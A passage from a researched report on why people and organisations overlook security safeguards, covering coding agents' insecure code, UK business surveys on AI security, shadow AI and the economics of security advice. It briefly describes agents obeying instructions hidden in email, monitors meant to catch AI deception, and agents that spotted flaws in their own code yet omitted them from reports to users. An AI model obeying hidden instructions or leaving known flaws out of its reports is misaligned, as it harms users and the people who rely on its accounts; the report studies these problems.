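Subramonyam and colleagues based their argument on cognitive theory and an analysis of three existing interfaces, and did not measure how often people leave out something important. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) still treats the gulf as a core challenge, and argues that interfaces must make models easier to guide and that models must get better at understanding users. The omission in the toast example is easy to notice, because anybody can hear that a toast has no jokes, but a program that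 lacks a security check looks the same as one that has it.

### Engineers who knew about security and did not ask for it

Bappy, Hossain and colleagues (2026), in *From Preventive to Reactive*, interviewed 15 professional software engineers about security and AI coding assistants. They then watched 14 of them use one, Google's Gemini CLI running Gemini 2.5 Pro. The engineers could choose between adding a way for users to update their profiles, setting up a new project, and fixing an upload function that mixed up different users' files. The instructions did not mention security, but each task raised a security question.

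All 14 participants left security out of their first prompt, although they had just spent an interview talking about it. (One passage of the paper puts the number at 12.) Only two caught a security problem that the task had not pointed out. One saw that the new profile code took the user's identity from the request, so anybody could edit anybody else's profile. The other waited until the assistant had finished and asked whether any security concerns remained, and the assistant raised a type of attack he had not thought of. The other 12 either did not check the code for security or were satisfied with code that still had flaws, so a satisfaction survey could miss these problems.

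Engineers who could name common vulnerabilities in the interview did not mention them in their prompts. They knew about the vulnerabilities but did not think of them while prompting. One said that with AI tools "security considerations take a backseat in my head." Bappy and colleagues conclude that assistants shift thinking about security from writing code to reviewing it, where it competes with deadlines. Engineers who trained before AI tools arrived did no better than those who had always had them.

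The study is small, and everyone in it did the tasks with an assistant, so it cannot show that the assistants caused the lapse. The stakes were also low. One engineer who was happy with the result said he would not have been happy with it in his actual job. But the interview probably made participants think about security more than they would on an ordinary working day.

### What a request for security changes

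In *Last Secure Code Benchmark*, Wu, Ge and colleagues (2026) measured what AI coding agents produce when nobody mentions security. They took 150 real vulnerabilities in existing software and removed the code around each one at three scales, from a single function to a large part of the project. Agents had to write the missing code from a description of what it should do. Hidden tests then checked whether the code worked and whether a known attack on it succeeded.

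Six agents wrote working code for 73.6% to 91.3% of the 450 tasks, but their code was both working and secure for only 16.4% to 25.1%. In one task, the model Kimi K3 rebuilt a feature for importing uploaded archives. It wrote 33 checks of its own, and its code passed all 14 hidden functional tests. The code failed all four security tests because it read the uploaded files with a default setting that lets a file determine what kinds of objects the program creates. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol chose the safe setting without being told to.

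The researchers then repeated the tasks with four of the agents, adding one sentence that asked for secure code free of plausible vulnerabilities. *Broken by Default* (2026) made a similar comparison with 50 programming prompts and five older models. Security instructions lowered the average share of vulnerable code only from 64.8% to 60.8%. The table shows the share of code that was insecure in each case. For the newer models, the figures are shares of the code that worked.

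| Model | Test | Security not mentioned | Security requested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | *Broken by Default*, April 2026 | 68% | 70% |
| GPT-4o | same | 66% | 58% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | same | 64% | 62% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | same | 60% | 60% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | Wu and colleagues, October 2026 | 76% | 73% |
| GLM-5.3 | same | 76% | 56% |
| Qwen3.8-Max | same | 75% | 59% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | same | 72% | 47% |

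The comparison within each row shows that one sentence made a large difference for three of the four newer models, and a user who did not think of security would not have written it. Comparing the two tests is less informative because they used different tasks, so the table does not show that newer models write worse code. The rates also do not apply to ordinary programs, because Wu and colleagues chose places where human programmers had already made a mistake, and favoured difficult ones.

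That sentence helped much less with some dangers than with others. Without it, the six agents together wrote working and secure code in 34.3% of attempts where the danger was a memory error, which a careful programmer prevents by adding a check at that point in the code. They succeeded in 0.7% of attempts where the program had to withhold certain information, and those tasks still had some of the lowest success rates when the sentence was added. Suppose the wholesaler's owner asks for a web page where customers can look up their invoices, and adds "make it secure". The agent may protect the passwords well and still not know which customers are allowed to see which prices.

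Specific requests for security work better than general ones, so people who already know what to ask for get the most protection. *The Illusion of Secure LLM Code* (2026) compared prompts for login systems and found that asking for a "secure" one improved security only modestly, while a prompt based on standards from NIST, the US standards agency, improved it clearly.

Anyone can copy a list of requirements that includes protections they have not imagined. In *The Effect of Security-Focused Prompts on Reported Findings* (Andročec, 2026), two coding agents, running Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, built 400 web applications from 100 descriptions. Half of the prompts included a standard paragraph requiring specific protections, such as hashed passwords and secure session cookies. Security scanners reported about 20 problems per application without the paragraph and 13 or 14 with it.

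But the agents also treated the protections as features to build. Among Node.js applications whose descriptions involved no user accounts, 95% got a login or session package when the prompt included the paragraph, compared with 45% when it did not. The average number of outside packages roughly doubled, and some of the new ones had known vulnerabilities. Serious warnings about the applications' own code fell from 103 to 54, while serious warnings about packages rose from 198 to 344. These warnings came from scanners, and Andročec did not confirm that anyone could exploit the reported flaws. Copying the paragraph into a prompt is like asking a compromised question in Taylor's sense, because the user requests what is on the list whether or not the application needs it.

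### Will better models supply what nobody requests?

A good electrician fits a circuit breaker whether or not the customer has heard of one, and perhaps a good enough model will likewise add protections that users haven't asked for. Some evidence supports this. Compagna (2026), writing for the security company Endor Labs, reports that Claude Fable 5.1 produced secure solutions to 37.4% of real-world coding tasks, compared with 32.4% for Claude Opus 5 and 19.6% for the previous version of Fable. *SecureVibe* (2026) found that GPT-5.6 Sol's secure solutions more often involved planning and testing for unstated security requirements, and argues that developers can train agents to do this. Different agents also seem to know different things about security. The six agents that Wu and colleagues tested securely solved 44% of the tasks between them, but the best single agent solved only 25.1%.

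Results from Veracode, which sells security testing, are less encouraging. Without mentioning security, its researchers ask models to complete short functions, then scan the code for known flaws. On average, 55% of the results were secure in Veracode's *Spring 2026 GenAI Code Security Update* (2026) and 56% in its *LLMs Are Getting Smarter, But Not Safer* (2026), almost the same as a year before. The leading models' scores have not changed much either. They are reported in Watson's *OpenAI AI models lead secure code generation as rivals stagnate* (2025) (GPT-5 Mini), eSecurity Planet's *Veracode Finds AI-Generated Code Still Struggles With Security* (Claude Opus 4.8), and Veracode's *GPT-5.6 Sol Shows Why a Better Model Isn’t a Uniformly Safer Model* (the most recent result).

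| Model | Date of result | Insecure code |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Mini | November 2025 | 28% |
| GPT-5.5 | July 2026 | 32% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | July 2026 | 38% |
| Qwen3.7-max | July 2026 | 50% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | August 2026 | about 30% |

Veracode tests models without the tools that let an agent explore a project and check its own work, so its tests may miss some of the improvement that Compagna found. But agents also imitate the code they find in a project, which can make their own code less secure. In *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases*, Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) gave agents identical tasks in real C and C++ projects and varied only the security of similar code elsewhere in the project. GPT-5.6 Sol wrote secure code 91% of the time when the existing examples were secure and 42% of the time when they were not. The gap was at least 25 percentage points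 for all five models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, the newest in any of these experiments. A general reminder about security narrowed the gap but did not close it.

The same agents could often identify the flaws when asked. When Sun and colleagues asked GPT-6 Astra "Does it contain any bugs?" about the flawed code it had just written, it identified the flaw in 75.8% of cases, but it had not mentioned the flaw in any of its closing messages to the user. Claude Opus 5.5 identified the flaw in 64.2% of cases and had warned the user in 11.8%. The question is a strong hint, and because every program under review was flawed, the experiment does not show how often the agents would raise false alarms. Still, users would usually have learned of the flaw if they had thought to ask, but rarely otherwise.

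As models improve, people may lose even more by not asking for security. The older models in *Broken by Default* gained little from a request for security. Andročec notes that in BaxBench, a 2025 test, a reminder helped models trained to reason at length but not others. In the experiment by Wu and colleagues, GPT-5.6 Sol was the most secure of the four models without the reminder and also gained the most from it. Four models and a few dissimilar tests can't establish a trend, but so far models seem to be improving faster at providing security when asked than when not asked.

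Some of the remaining gap should close as models improve, because a memory check is part of good programming whoever the customer is. Rules that exist only inside a firm are harder to handle, because programming skill doesn't reveal, for example, whether two branches of the same builder may see each other's invoices on the wholesaler's new page. A cautious model could keep the branches' invoices separate and risk annoying the builder. It could also ask the owner, much as the librarian asked the engineer which terminals he meant, and the owner might then have to think about the rule for the first time.

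## How many organisations that use AI overlook its safeguards?

Nobody has counted the organisations in the wholesaler's position, and doing so would be hard because asking owners about prompt injection makes them aware of it. Researchers have instead measured whether organisations have security practices for AI, whether they have heard of official advice, and what reasons they give for going without protection. Most of the direct evidence comes from the United Kingdom, where the government has surveyed both buyers and sellers of safeguards.

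### Security practices for AI

The UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) commissions a yearly survey on how businesses handle cyber security, and the 2025/2026 round was the first to include a section on AI. For the *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026* (2026), the polling company Ipsos questioned a random sample of 2,112 businesses between August and December 2025, mostly by telephone. It weighted the answers to represent UK businesses other than sole traders and firms with no computers or online presence.

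Of these businesses, 21% had adopted some AI tools, 4% were adopting them and 6% were actively considering it. Among these three groups, which make up 31% of the businesses, 24% said they had cyber security practices or processes to manage the risks of AI. Another 38% planned to introduce some in the next 12 months, and 31% had no plans to.

About 7% of all UK businesses had security practices for AI (24% of the 31% that were using AI or seriously considering it). The figure is low mainly because more than two-thirds of businesses were doing neither. The 24% is a better guide to neglect, but it includes businesses that were only considering AI and so had nothing to secure yet. DSIT does not give separate figures for users and those still considering it, but the table shows the range of answers its published figures allow.

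| If the businesses with practices are... | Share of businesses already using AI that have practices |
|---|---|
| all among those already using AI | 35% |
| spread evenly over the three groups | 24% |
| every business now adopting AI, and otherwise current users | 16% |

Even in the first row, the most generous case, about 65% of businesses that already used AI had no security practices for it, or had a spokesperson who did not know of any.

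Some of those businesses may need nothing special. A firm that uses a chatbot to tidy up its letters runs little risk from hidden instructions, and ordinary controls can reduce the danger from an agent. For example, 73% of all businesses restrict administrator and access rights to specific people, and a firm that applied the same rule to its agent would limit the damage an attacker could do. The 38% with plans are also hard to interpret, because it is easy to tell an interviewer that you intend to do something sensible, especially if the question gave you the idea.

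The person Ipsos interviewed by telephone was also often not a specialist, although Ipsos asked for whoever was most responsible for cyber security. In businesses with one to nine employees, only 3% of these people worked in IT, and in businesses the size of the wholesaler, the most common job was office manager. Many did not know basic facts about their business's protection. For example, 22% could not say whether it had insurance against cyber attacks.

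### Official advice and unknown insurance

It is easier to find out whether people have heard of a named scheme than whether they have thought of a danger. Interviewers read out the names of five government security initiatives, and respondents said which they had heard of.

| Initiative | All businesses | 1–9 staff | 10–49 | 50–249 | 250 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber Aware, a public campaign | 30% | 29% | 30% | 44% | 60% |
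| Software Security Code of Practice | 22% | 21% | 23% | 29% | 51% |
| 10 Steps to Cyber Security, a guide | 17% | 15% | 23% | 34% | 49% |
| Cyber Essentials, a certificate for basic protections | 17% | 14% | 25% | 56% | 64% |
| Cyber Governance Code of Practice | 16% | 14% | 18% | 32% | 51% |

Reading out a list of sources helps people remember which ones they used. When interviewers gave no list and asked businesses where they had looked for security advice, only 1% named the National Cyber Security Centre, the government's expert body.

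None of the five initiatives is specifically about AI, and a business can have a protection without knowing the scheme that recommends it. While 17% of businesses had heard of Cyber Essentials, 24% reported technical controls in all five areas it covers, and only 5% held the certificate. About half of businesses have an outside security provider, which may well have set up the controls.

Businesses that know of government guidance do not always act on it. Of the 58% of businesses that recognised at least one piece of guidance, 38% said they had changed something as a result and 46% had done nothing. So roughly 22% of all businesses reported a change. Those that did nothing might have forgotten the guidance, rejected it or already done what it recommended.

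The best measure of unawareness in DSIT's survey is a question about insurance against cyber attacks. Ipsos asked 267 businesses without this insurance why they didn't have it, and they could give more than one reason.

| Reason for having no cyber insurance | Share of uninsured businesses |
|---|---|
| Not aware of cyber insurance | 39% |
| Not a budgetary priority | 34% |
| Leadership not interested | 27% |
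| Too expensive | 19% |
| Not needed, or no relevant risk | 13% |

Unawareness was the most common reason for not having cyber insurance, and twice as common as a high price. About 31% of businesses had no cyber insurance, so roughly 12% of all businesses were uninsured and did not know they could buy it. Money still mattered, since businesses for which insurance was "not a budgetary priority" might have bought it if it were cheaper. Safeguards for AI agents are newer than cyber insurance and awareness of them may be even lower, but DSIT published no comparable list of reasons for not using them.

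### What AI users said in 2024

An older survey, DSIT's *AI Cyber Security Survey* (2024), did ask AI users for their reasons. IFF Research telephoned businesses in January and February 2024 and interviewed 350 that were using AI or planned to. The results are now dated. ChatGPT was the product users named most often, and few businesses had yet connected an AI agent to anything important.

Of the 239 businesses already using AI, 40% had security practices specifically for it, 47% had none and 13% were unsure. IFF then asked businesses without such practices, or with no intention of having them, why not. The most common answers were:

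- They had not considered it or did not know enough about it (14%).
- They did not use AI for anything sensitive (14%).
- They did not use AI widely enough to need special measures (11%).
- Their general security practices covered it (10%).

About 140 businesses were in this group, so 14% is about 20 of them. Taken at face value, the answers suggest that unawareness explains about one in seven missing safeguards. That is probably too low, because a business might say "We don't use it for anything sensitive" after a careful review or after a few seconds' thought during the call. If every business that gave the second or third answer made it up on the spot, and no business gave more than one answer, the share that had never considered the matter would be 39%.

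Of the 150 businesses that told IFF they had practices or were planning them, 29% did not know what the practices were. The practice they named most often, at 27%, was a firewall for AI. An ordinary network firewall would not stop an instruction hidden in an email that the firm wants to receive.

IFF also asked all 350 businesses whether they expected AI companies to build any particular security requirements or features into their systems. 39% said no and 33% were unsure, while 11% mentioned data protection and privacy and 2% mentioned protection against hacking. Most of these businesses were using AI or about to, yet 72% named no protection they expected. This is about as close as a survey has come to recording an unvoiced need, although a few businesses may have said no because they doubted AI companies would provide protections, not because they had none in mind.

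Buyers who do not know which safeguards they need may be leaving them to the seller. In the 2025 survey, DSIT found that 38% of businesses did not treat security as a major concern when buying software because they bought from established companies. Another 12% did not consider it at all. In 2024, only 31% of businesses that had bought ready-made AI products had security practices for them, compared with 63% of those that had paid somebody to develop a system. Perhaps commissioning a system forces a business to discuss what the system should and should not do, although only 35 businesses had commissioned one.

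Surveys found that 40% of businesses protected their AI in early 2024 and 24% in late 2025, but the difference does not show that AI security got worse. The 40% covers only businesses already using AI, while the 24% includes those still considering it. Counting current users alone could raise the later figure to 35%. The samples also differ. For the 2024 survey, DSIT chose sectors where AI was likely to be common or an attack especially harmful, deliberately included many medium and large businesses, and did not weight the results. Only 3% of the businesses that IFF called completed an interview, and those that did were unusually careful, with 29% following the Cyber Essentials standard, compared with 5% in the breaches survey of 2023. A fall from 40% to 24% is about what one would expect from surveying a more ordinary set of businesses, even if none had changed their behaviour.

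### What the sellers say

Companies that sell security have their own view of why customers don't buy it. Pye Tait Consulting surveyed 200 software security providers and 50 AI security providers between November 2025 and January 2026 for DSIT's *Mapping of the AI and software security services market* (2026). The 50 were nearly half of the AI security providers DSIT knew of in the UK.

These AI security providers rated their clients' interest, on a scale from 1 to 10, at 7.2 for secure development, 6.9 for secure design and 6.2 for the stages after a system goes into use. Only those later stages concern a firm like the wholesaler, which buys a finished agent and has no part in building it.

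Pye Tait asked for explanations only from providers that had scored interest at 5 or below. Software security providers most often said that clients thought their existing measures were enough, or that clients underestimated the likelihood or impact of a breach. AI security providers gave the same two reasons and added that security was not a priority for the client. Some also said that customers were poorly informed about threats. DSIT warns that few AI security providers answered this question.

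The survey's respondents are sellers describing buyers. A seller who has failed to make a sale would rather believe that the customer underestimates the danger than that the product is poor. Sellers also know most about the people who speak to them. The wholesaler's owner has never called an AI security company, so no provider can report what the owner thinks. The survey therefore probably overstates interest in AI security across the economy, and it covers customers who misjudge a danger better than those who have never heard of it.

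The gap in knowledge between the two sides is easier to establish. When asked directly, 81% of software security providers knew of the Software Security Code of Practice, compared with 22% of businesses in general. (The code is mainly for companies that make software, but DSIT also wants buyers to use it when choosing suppliers.)

Most providers (71%) said a substantial increase in demand would encourage them to offer more AI security services, and 51% mentioned legislation.

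High prices explain only part of the weak interest. Of 236 AI security services that providers described, 35% were free to the client and 37% cost £50,000 a year or more. DSIT concludes that cost is less likely to be a significant barrier for smaller organisations. That may be too optimistic, since the free services are not necessarily the ones a small firm needs, but some protection seems to go unused even when it is free.

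### Weak demand for AI assurance

The government had already reached a similar view of AI assurance. DSIT's *Assuring a Responsible Future for AI* (2024) concluded that demand for assurance was below its potential because customers did not understand the risks of AI, the rules that applied to them or the value of assurance. The report drew on an online survey of 1,347 business leaders in seven industries, 30 interviews and an economic analysis. The survey, which is also out of date now, measured how familiar leaders were with particular methods.

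| Method | Business leaders familiar with it |
|---|---|
| Risk assessment | 98% |
| Performance testing | 94% |
| Compliance audit | 94% |
| Bias audit | 62% |
| Conformity assessment | 61% |
| Model card (a document describing an AI model and its limits) | 37% |
| Red teaming (attacking a system on purpose to find its weaknesses) | 35% |

Companies have used the most familiar methods for decades outside AI. A leader who knows what a risk assessment is may never have considered doing one on an AI system, so the 98% figure does not measure readiness. Familiarity was lowest for newer methods, including red teaming, which might show a firm that its agent follows instructions in hidden text.

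The size of the missing demand is much less certain. DSIT put the gap between actual sales and possible spending at £1.08 billion to £5.05 billion, a range so wide that it mostly reflects how little anybody knew. Frontier Economics' *Unlocking the growth potential of the UK's AI assurance market*, the economic study behind these estimates, named four barriers: information asymmetries, positive externalities, uncertainty about the AI market and coordination failure. Only the first is about what people know. Positive externalities would hold demand down even among perfectly informed buyers, because part of the benefit of a safer AI system goes to people who do not pay for it, such as the wholesaler's suppliers.

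Customers may also have good reasons to hesitate. The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) lists four problems in the market for independent assurance: quality, skills, access to information and innovation. It cites a World Privacy Forum finding that as many as 38% of AI governance tools may use measures that could cause harm. A buyer who avoids this market has not necessarily overlooked it. The roadmap mentions lack of awareness only when discussing why companies may withhold information from their auditors. One of several reasons it gives is that some companies do not know what risks their systems pose. These companies have already hired an auditor, so even customers who have bought a safeguard may not know enough for it to work.

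Defence is a useful comparison because everyone there already knows that adversaries exist. Knack, Shute and Ashurst (2026), in *Growing the UK's AI Assurance Market in Defence and Security*, still found that a range of factors limited demand as well as supply. A summary from techUK, the technology industry's trade body, *Growing the UK's AI assurance market in defence and security*, attributes the weak demand to confusion about what is on offer, barriers to sharing information, organisational culture, lack of funding and slow procurement. The confusion is a lack of awareness of the products rather than the threats, and the other barriers would remain even if every official knew all the threats.

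### Rules that staff do not know

Surveys that treat a business as a single respondent miss what its staff do. *From Frontier to Shadow AI* (Baruwal Chhetri, Tariq and colleagues, 2026) examines "shadow AI", the AI tools that employees use without approval. It draws on interviews, held between December 2025 and April 2026, with 32 senior people at 27 Australian organisations that supply energy, water or communications. These organisations work under strict security laws, so they should be among the least likely to overlook a safeguard.

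Interviewees at 26 of the 27 organisations reported shadow AI; the remaining organisation had blocked unapproved tools early. Staff used chatbots to draft reports, look up regulations and write code, and in the process uploaded engineering drawings, spreadsheets and sometimes personal information. At one organisation, leak-detection software raised more than 1,300 alerts in a month. Interviewees mostly attributed the problem to employees not realising which information was sensitive or which tools they were allowed to use. Many organisations trained their staff to handle data carefully, but the training rarely mentioned shadow AI.

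Unawareness is only part of the explanation, though. Interviewees also described deadlines, slow approval of official tools and public chatbots that worked better. In some organisations, staff kept using the public tools after the employer had provided an approved one. One interviewee had used shadow AI to prepare a technical report, and somebody invited to discuss the subject with researchers presumably knew the rules. As in the survey of security providers, managers were explaining the behaviour of their staff, which weakens the evidence. They may have cited unawareness because it is a kind and easy explanation to give about a colleague.

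Some organisations found that software suppliers had switched on AI features in products they already used, before anyone had assessed the risk. This casts some doubt on the figures for UK businesses, because a firm can't report AI it doesn't know it has. In the breaches survey, 45% of businesses said AI was not relevant to them, but some of them may have been using it inside their email or accounting software.

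The interviewees reported no unapproved AI agents, only people typing into chatbots. Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues note that senior staff may not see everything that happens on the front line, so unapproved agents may still exist.

People can know a lot about AI without knowing the rules for using it. *Uneven Self-Reported AI Use* (Verì, 2026) describes interviews at a private software company between July and September 2026. Of 65 employees who answered a question about the company's AI policy, 41 were not aware of one, 18 were aware of one but unclear on the details, and 6 said they knew it and followed it. Frequent users did little better than the rest, as 31 of the 36 who used AI most often were unaware of a policy or unclear on its details.

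This striking result is weaker evidence than it seems. Verì did not establish whether the company had a policy, and if it had none, the 41 were right. The answer choices also included no honest option for an employee who knew the policy but ignored it. The 65 were employees who were available and willing to talk to a colleague, rather than a random sample, and they all worked for one company.

A smaller result bears more directly on the wholesaler's problem. Verì asked ten people in one team whether the AI they used could carry out actions, and under what control. One said it could act unsupervised, three said it needed approval, two said it could not act and four were unsure. Ten people are too few to prove much, but they worked for a software company, so it would be understandable if an owner who sells bricks didn't know either.

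People at this company did express some needs. In separate interviews to plan the study, six of twelve people chose training as a priority, six chose questions about security and privacy, and five chose questions about company rules. They chose from a list, which is easier than thinking of a need unaided.

### Can sales measure the need?

People in the AI safety field have proposed a more practical way to test demand, by selling safeguards and seeing who buys them. In *The case for AGI safety products*, Marius Hobbhahn argues that some products can both make a profit and reduce the risks of artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people. Hobbhahn has a stake in whether such products sell, because his organisation, Apollo Research, is building tools to monitor and control AI coding agents.

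Hobbhahn's argument depends on what he calls transfer, where a product that solves one safety problem also helps with another. Companies that deploy agents today want to stop them leaking secrets or obeying attackers. Few are looking for protection against a future AI system that secretly works against its owners. Hobbhahn thinks products for the first problem can help with the second in two ways. The method may carry over, as when a company builds a well-calibrated monitor to catch leaks and later adapts it to catch deception. Or the same solution may serve both purposes, since limits on access restrain both dishonest employees and misbehaving models. He also expects future systems to be similar enough to present ones for today's tools to remain useful. If they are, the market could be very large. IT security is about 5% to 10% of the size of the IT market, and Hobbhahn suggests that AI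 safety could reach a similar scale as AI takes over more of the economy.

Other supporters of safety companies argue that selling a tool shows whether anyone wants it. Researchers who live on grants can spend years on a tool that nobody wants, while a company that does the same runs out of money. These supporters also say that a product turns a vague worry into an ordinary purchase, which managers know how to weigh against its price. And a company whose software runs inside its customers' systems sees failures that an outside researcher would never hear about.

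The main objection is that customers will pay to stop failures that embarrass them or cost them money, such as a chatbot inventing a refund policy, but have much less reason to pay for preventing harm that falls on other people or has not happened yet. A company that follows its revenue will therefore drift towards the work that sells. Hobbhahn concedes that there are many ways to get "pulled sideways" from the core problem towards short-term profit, and that many parts of safety research would gain nothing from having to make money. Critics add that companies founded to work on safety have tended to abandon it, while supporters reply that there have been too few such companies to call this a pattern.

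The objection is stronger when potential buyers are unaware of the danger, because sales figures do not show why they did not buy. A company that treats poor sales as proof that it chose the wrong problem could drop exactly the products that address the dangers buyers know least about.

The case for learning from customers' systems is stronger. A monitoring company hired to catch leaks may find hidden instructions in a customer's email, even if nobody asked it to look for them. Its records could then show a need that doesn't appear in its sales figures. But the records cover only companies that bought monitoring, and those are likely to be the ones that already worry about security.

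The Information reported around April 2025 that corporate customers had been relatively slow to buy software for evaluating AI systems, even though investors liked the start-ups that made it. One example was Weights & Biases, which sells tools to AI developers and had started selling an evaluation product called Weave about a year earlier. By December 2024 the company's sales were running at $50 million a year, and Weave accounted for 2% of that, or about $1 million.

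That is weak evidence of unawareness. Weave had been on sale for less than a year, and a million dollars is not a bad start for a new product. Its customers were also developers, who would already have known that language models make things up. They could write their own tests or use non-profit developers' tools, such as Inspect and Docent, which Hobbhahn praises. Slow sales to people who knew the problem well suggest that they had alternatives or did not think the product was worth the money.

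The 2026 evidence suggests that the British AI security market is growing, though it covers sellers and their impressions more than sales. DSIT's researchers identified 66 AI security providers in 2025 and 111 in 2026, but part of that increase may come from better searching. A few of the providers that Pye Tait interviewed could not yet give a price because their services were still at the proof-of-concept stage.

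## Do people overlook safeguards, or decide against them?

A firm that lets its AI agent pay invoices without approval may have considered requiring approval and decided against it. If most such firms have done so, telling them about prompt injection would mostly waste their time. *So Long, And No Thanks for the Externalities* (Herley, 2009) contains the best-known argument of this kind, about ordinary computer users. Herley argues that people who choose weak passwords and click through warnings are behaving rationally, because following security advice takes more effort than the protection is worth to them.

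### When the advice costs more than the crime

Everyone who follows a piece of security advice spends time on it, but the advice helps only the few who would otherwise have become victims. By Herley's test, advice is worth following only if

cost of following the advice < Δp × H

where Δp is how much the advice lowers a person's yearly chance of becoming a victim, and H is the harm a victim suffers.

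Herley applied this to phishing, in which criminals use fake emails and websites to steal passwords. Yearly losses to phishing in the United States were about $60 million, or 33 cents for each of the 180 million adults online. At the minimum wage of $7.25 an hour, a person earns 33 cents in under three minutes. Advice that takes longer than that to follow each year isn't worth the time, even if it stops phishing completely. Following it may not benefit the user at all, since most banks refund the stolen money.

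Following the advice to check web addresses would take users more time in total than victims lose to phishing. If 0.37% of users fall for phishing each year and each spends 10 hours clearing up, the average loss is 2.2 minutes per user. Checking addresses for a minute a day takes 365 minutes a year, about 164 times as much.

For the wholesaler, whether payment approval is worthwhile depends on which payments the owner checks. Suppose approval cuts the yearly chance of a $20,000 loss from 2% to 0.5%, which is worth $300 a year. Checking every payment, at ten minutes a week and $30 an hour, costs $260 a year, so approval is barely worth having. Checking only payments to new accounts, at one minute a week, costs $26 a year. An owner could reasonably decline the first version, but not the second.

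Herley's figures show that ignoring the advice could be sensible, but not that anybody worked this out. Herley assumes that users "perform an implicit cost/benefit calculation", but a person who had never heard of the advice would behave in the same way. Herley also points out that experts have no good data on how many accounts are lost to weak passwords. Users presumably have even less, so if ignoring the advice is the right choice, some of them made it by luck.

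Early replies to the paper were friendly. Schneier (2009), in *Users Rationally Rejecting Security Advice*, wrote that it "sounds like me". Shostack + Friends Blog's *Rational Ignorance* (2009) took its title from the economic term for not learning about something when doing so takes more effort than the knowledge is likely to be worth. The term fits someone facing the US government's list of 51 security tips, each of which led to at least a page of text. It also blurs the line between overlooking a safeguard and declining it, because someone who sensibly decides not to read the list may never learn about the one tip that would have been worth following.

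Later work adopted Herley's method more than the conclusion. Herley had estimated the costs of three kinds of advice, and *Costs and benefits of authentication advice* (2020) set out a formal way to identify the costs and benefits of any kind, for organisations as well as users. In Microsoft's *A Fresh Perspective on Internet Security*, Herley takes a milder position than the earlier paper's title suggests, saying that strong passwords help but that it is unclear whether they help enough to justify the effort.

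### A bank account with a known risk

Redmiles, Mazurek and Dickerson (2018), in *Dancing Pigs or Externalities?*, tested whether people weigh costs and risks. They recruited 150 workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to log in to a simulated bank account over five days. At the end, participants kept the account's balance, up to $5, unless a simulated hacker had emptied it.

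When they signed up, participants saw their chance of being hacked (1%, 20% or 50%) and the share of hacks that two-factor authentication would stop (50% or 90%). They then chose whether to turn it on, which meant entering a code from a text message at every login. Of the 125 people who finished, 107 also completed a second round with a newly assigned risk.

The researchers valued participants' time at $4.97 an hour and compared the cost of the extra logins with the expected saving. Two-factor authentication was never worth the time at the lowest risk, where it saved an average of 2.5 cents, but always was at the highest, where it saved $2.25. In the first round 51% of participants turned it on, and in the second 56% did. The table shows how many made the financially better choice.

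| | Lowest risk | Medium risk | Highest risk | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First round | 33% | 48% | 63% | 48% |
| Second round | 46% | 58% | 75% | 58% |

Redmiles and colleagues conclude that people are "boundedly rational", meaning that they consider costs and risks but often miss the best choice. The evidence is weaker than this conclusion suggests, because participants did no better than chance (50%) in the first round and only a little better in the second.

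In the researchers' statistical model, a higher stated risk made people more likely to turn on two-factor authentication. But their table implies that 67% of people at the lowest risk turned it on in the first round, compared with 63% at the highest, which is hard to reconcile with the model. People also tended to repeat their first choice, which was the only factor with a statistically significant effect in the fullest model of the second round.

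The experiment is more useful as a correction to Herley's averages. Redmiles and colleagues imagined that Mechanical Turk offered its workers two-factor authentication. They assumed that a quarter of the workers had a 20% yearly risk of being hacked and the rest had a 1% risk. If everyone used it, every thousand workers would together lose a net $126 of time and money. If only those with enough at stake used it, they would together gain $96 per thousand workers. The risks are invented, but the example shows how advice can be bad for the average person and still good for a minority. Among users of AI, a firm whose agent can pay suppliers is probably in such a minority.

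The experiment's sign-up page described the danger and asked for a decision, so no participant could be unaware of the danger. That may be why about half of them turned on two-factor authentication. Fewer than one in ten Google account holders had done so by early 2018, when people could open an account without considering it. Many participants also faced a much higher risk than an ordinary Google user, so the gap does not measure the effect of salience. Google's later totals are not comparable because the company began enrolling people automatically.

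### Why people avoid secure messaging

Some people want protection and still go without it. In 1999, Whitten and Tygar asked non-specialists to protect their email with the encryption program PGP 5.0. Only a third signed and encrypted a message correctly, according to *Obstacles to the Adoption of Secure Communication Tools*, by Abu-Salma, Danilova and colleagues. The participants knew what they were supposed to do, so ignorance of the danger cannot explain the failures.

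Whitten and Tygar also observed that security is usually a secondary goal, and Das and colleagues cite a 2004 field study by Dourish and others that found the same. This fits both explanations, because a person absorbed in writing an email may forget about encryption, or may think of it and decide it isn't worth the interruption.

In a study published in 2017, Abu-Salma and colleagues interviewed 60 people in the UK, most of them students, to learn why people did not use secure messaging tools. Fifty said they mainly used the tools that most of their contacts used. Cost influenced 47 participants, and 47 judged a tool's reliability by the quality of its calls and messages. Participants complained about awkward software but seldom gave up a tool because of it.

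Much of this looks like a reasonable decision. An encrypted messenger is useless to someone whose friends don't have it. Many participants had also clearly thought about eavesdroppers, because they had their own ways to protect themselves. Fifty-three thought it best to tell people sensitive things directly, and ten used private codes.

Other answers suggest that people were mistaken or forgot. Most participants thought no tool could protect them against a powerful adversary, so they saw secure tools as futile. The messenger Telegram offered full encryption only in a mode called Secret Chat. Participants who used Telegram did not use this mode with individual contacts, either because switching to it was a nuisance or because they forgot.

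The interviewer also asked what a secure tool should protect against. Nobody mentioned that an attacker might alter a message in transit, but everyone agreed that protection against this was important once the interviewer explained it. When the interviewer raised anonymity, participants said it was unimportant. They had apparently overlooked tampering, whereas anonymity did not interest them even after they had thought about it. But it is easy to agree with an interviewer, and the study did not follow participants to see whether they changed tools.

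Abu-Salma, Redmiles and colleagues, in *Exploring User Mental Models of End-to-End Encrypted Communication Tools*, suggest that adoption may no longer be the main challenge for encrypted messaging. People who already have an encrypted tool still need to avoid sending sensitive information through a less secure one.

### Telling people about their own water

Researchers can test the two explanations more directly by telling some people about a danger without changing the price or quality of the safeguard. If people had already considered the danger and decided against the safeguard, the information should have little effect on whether they adopt it.

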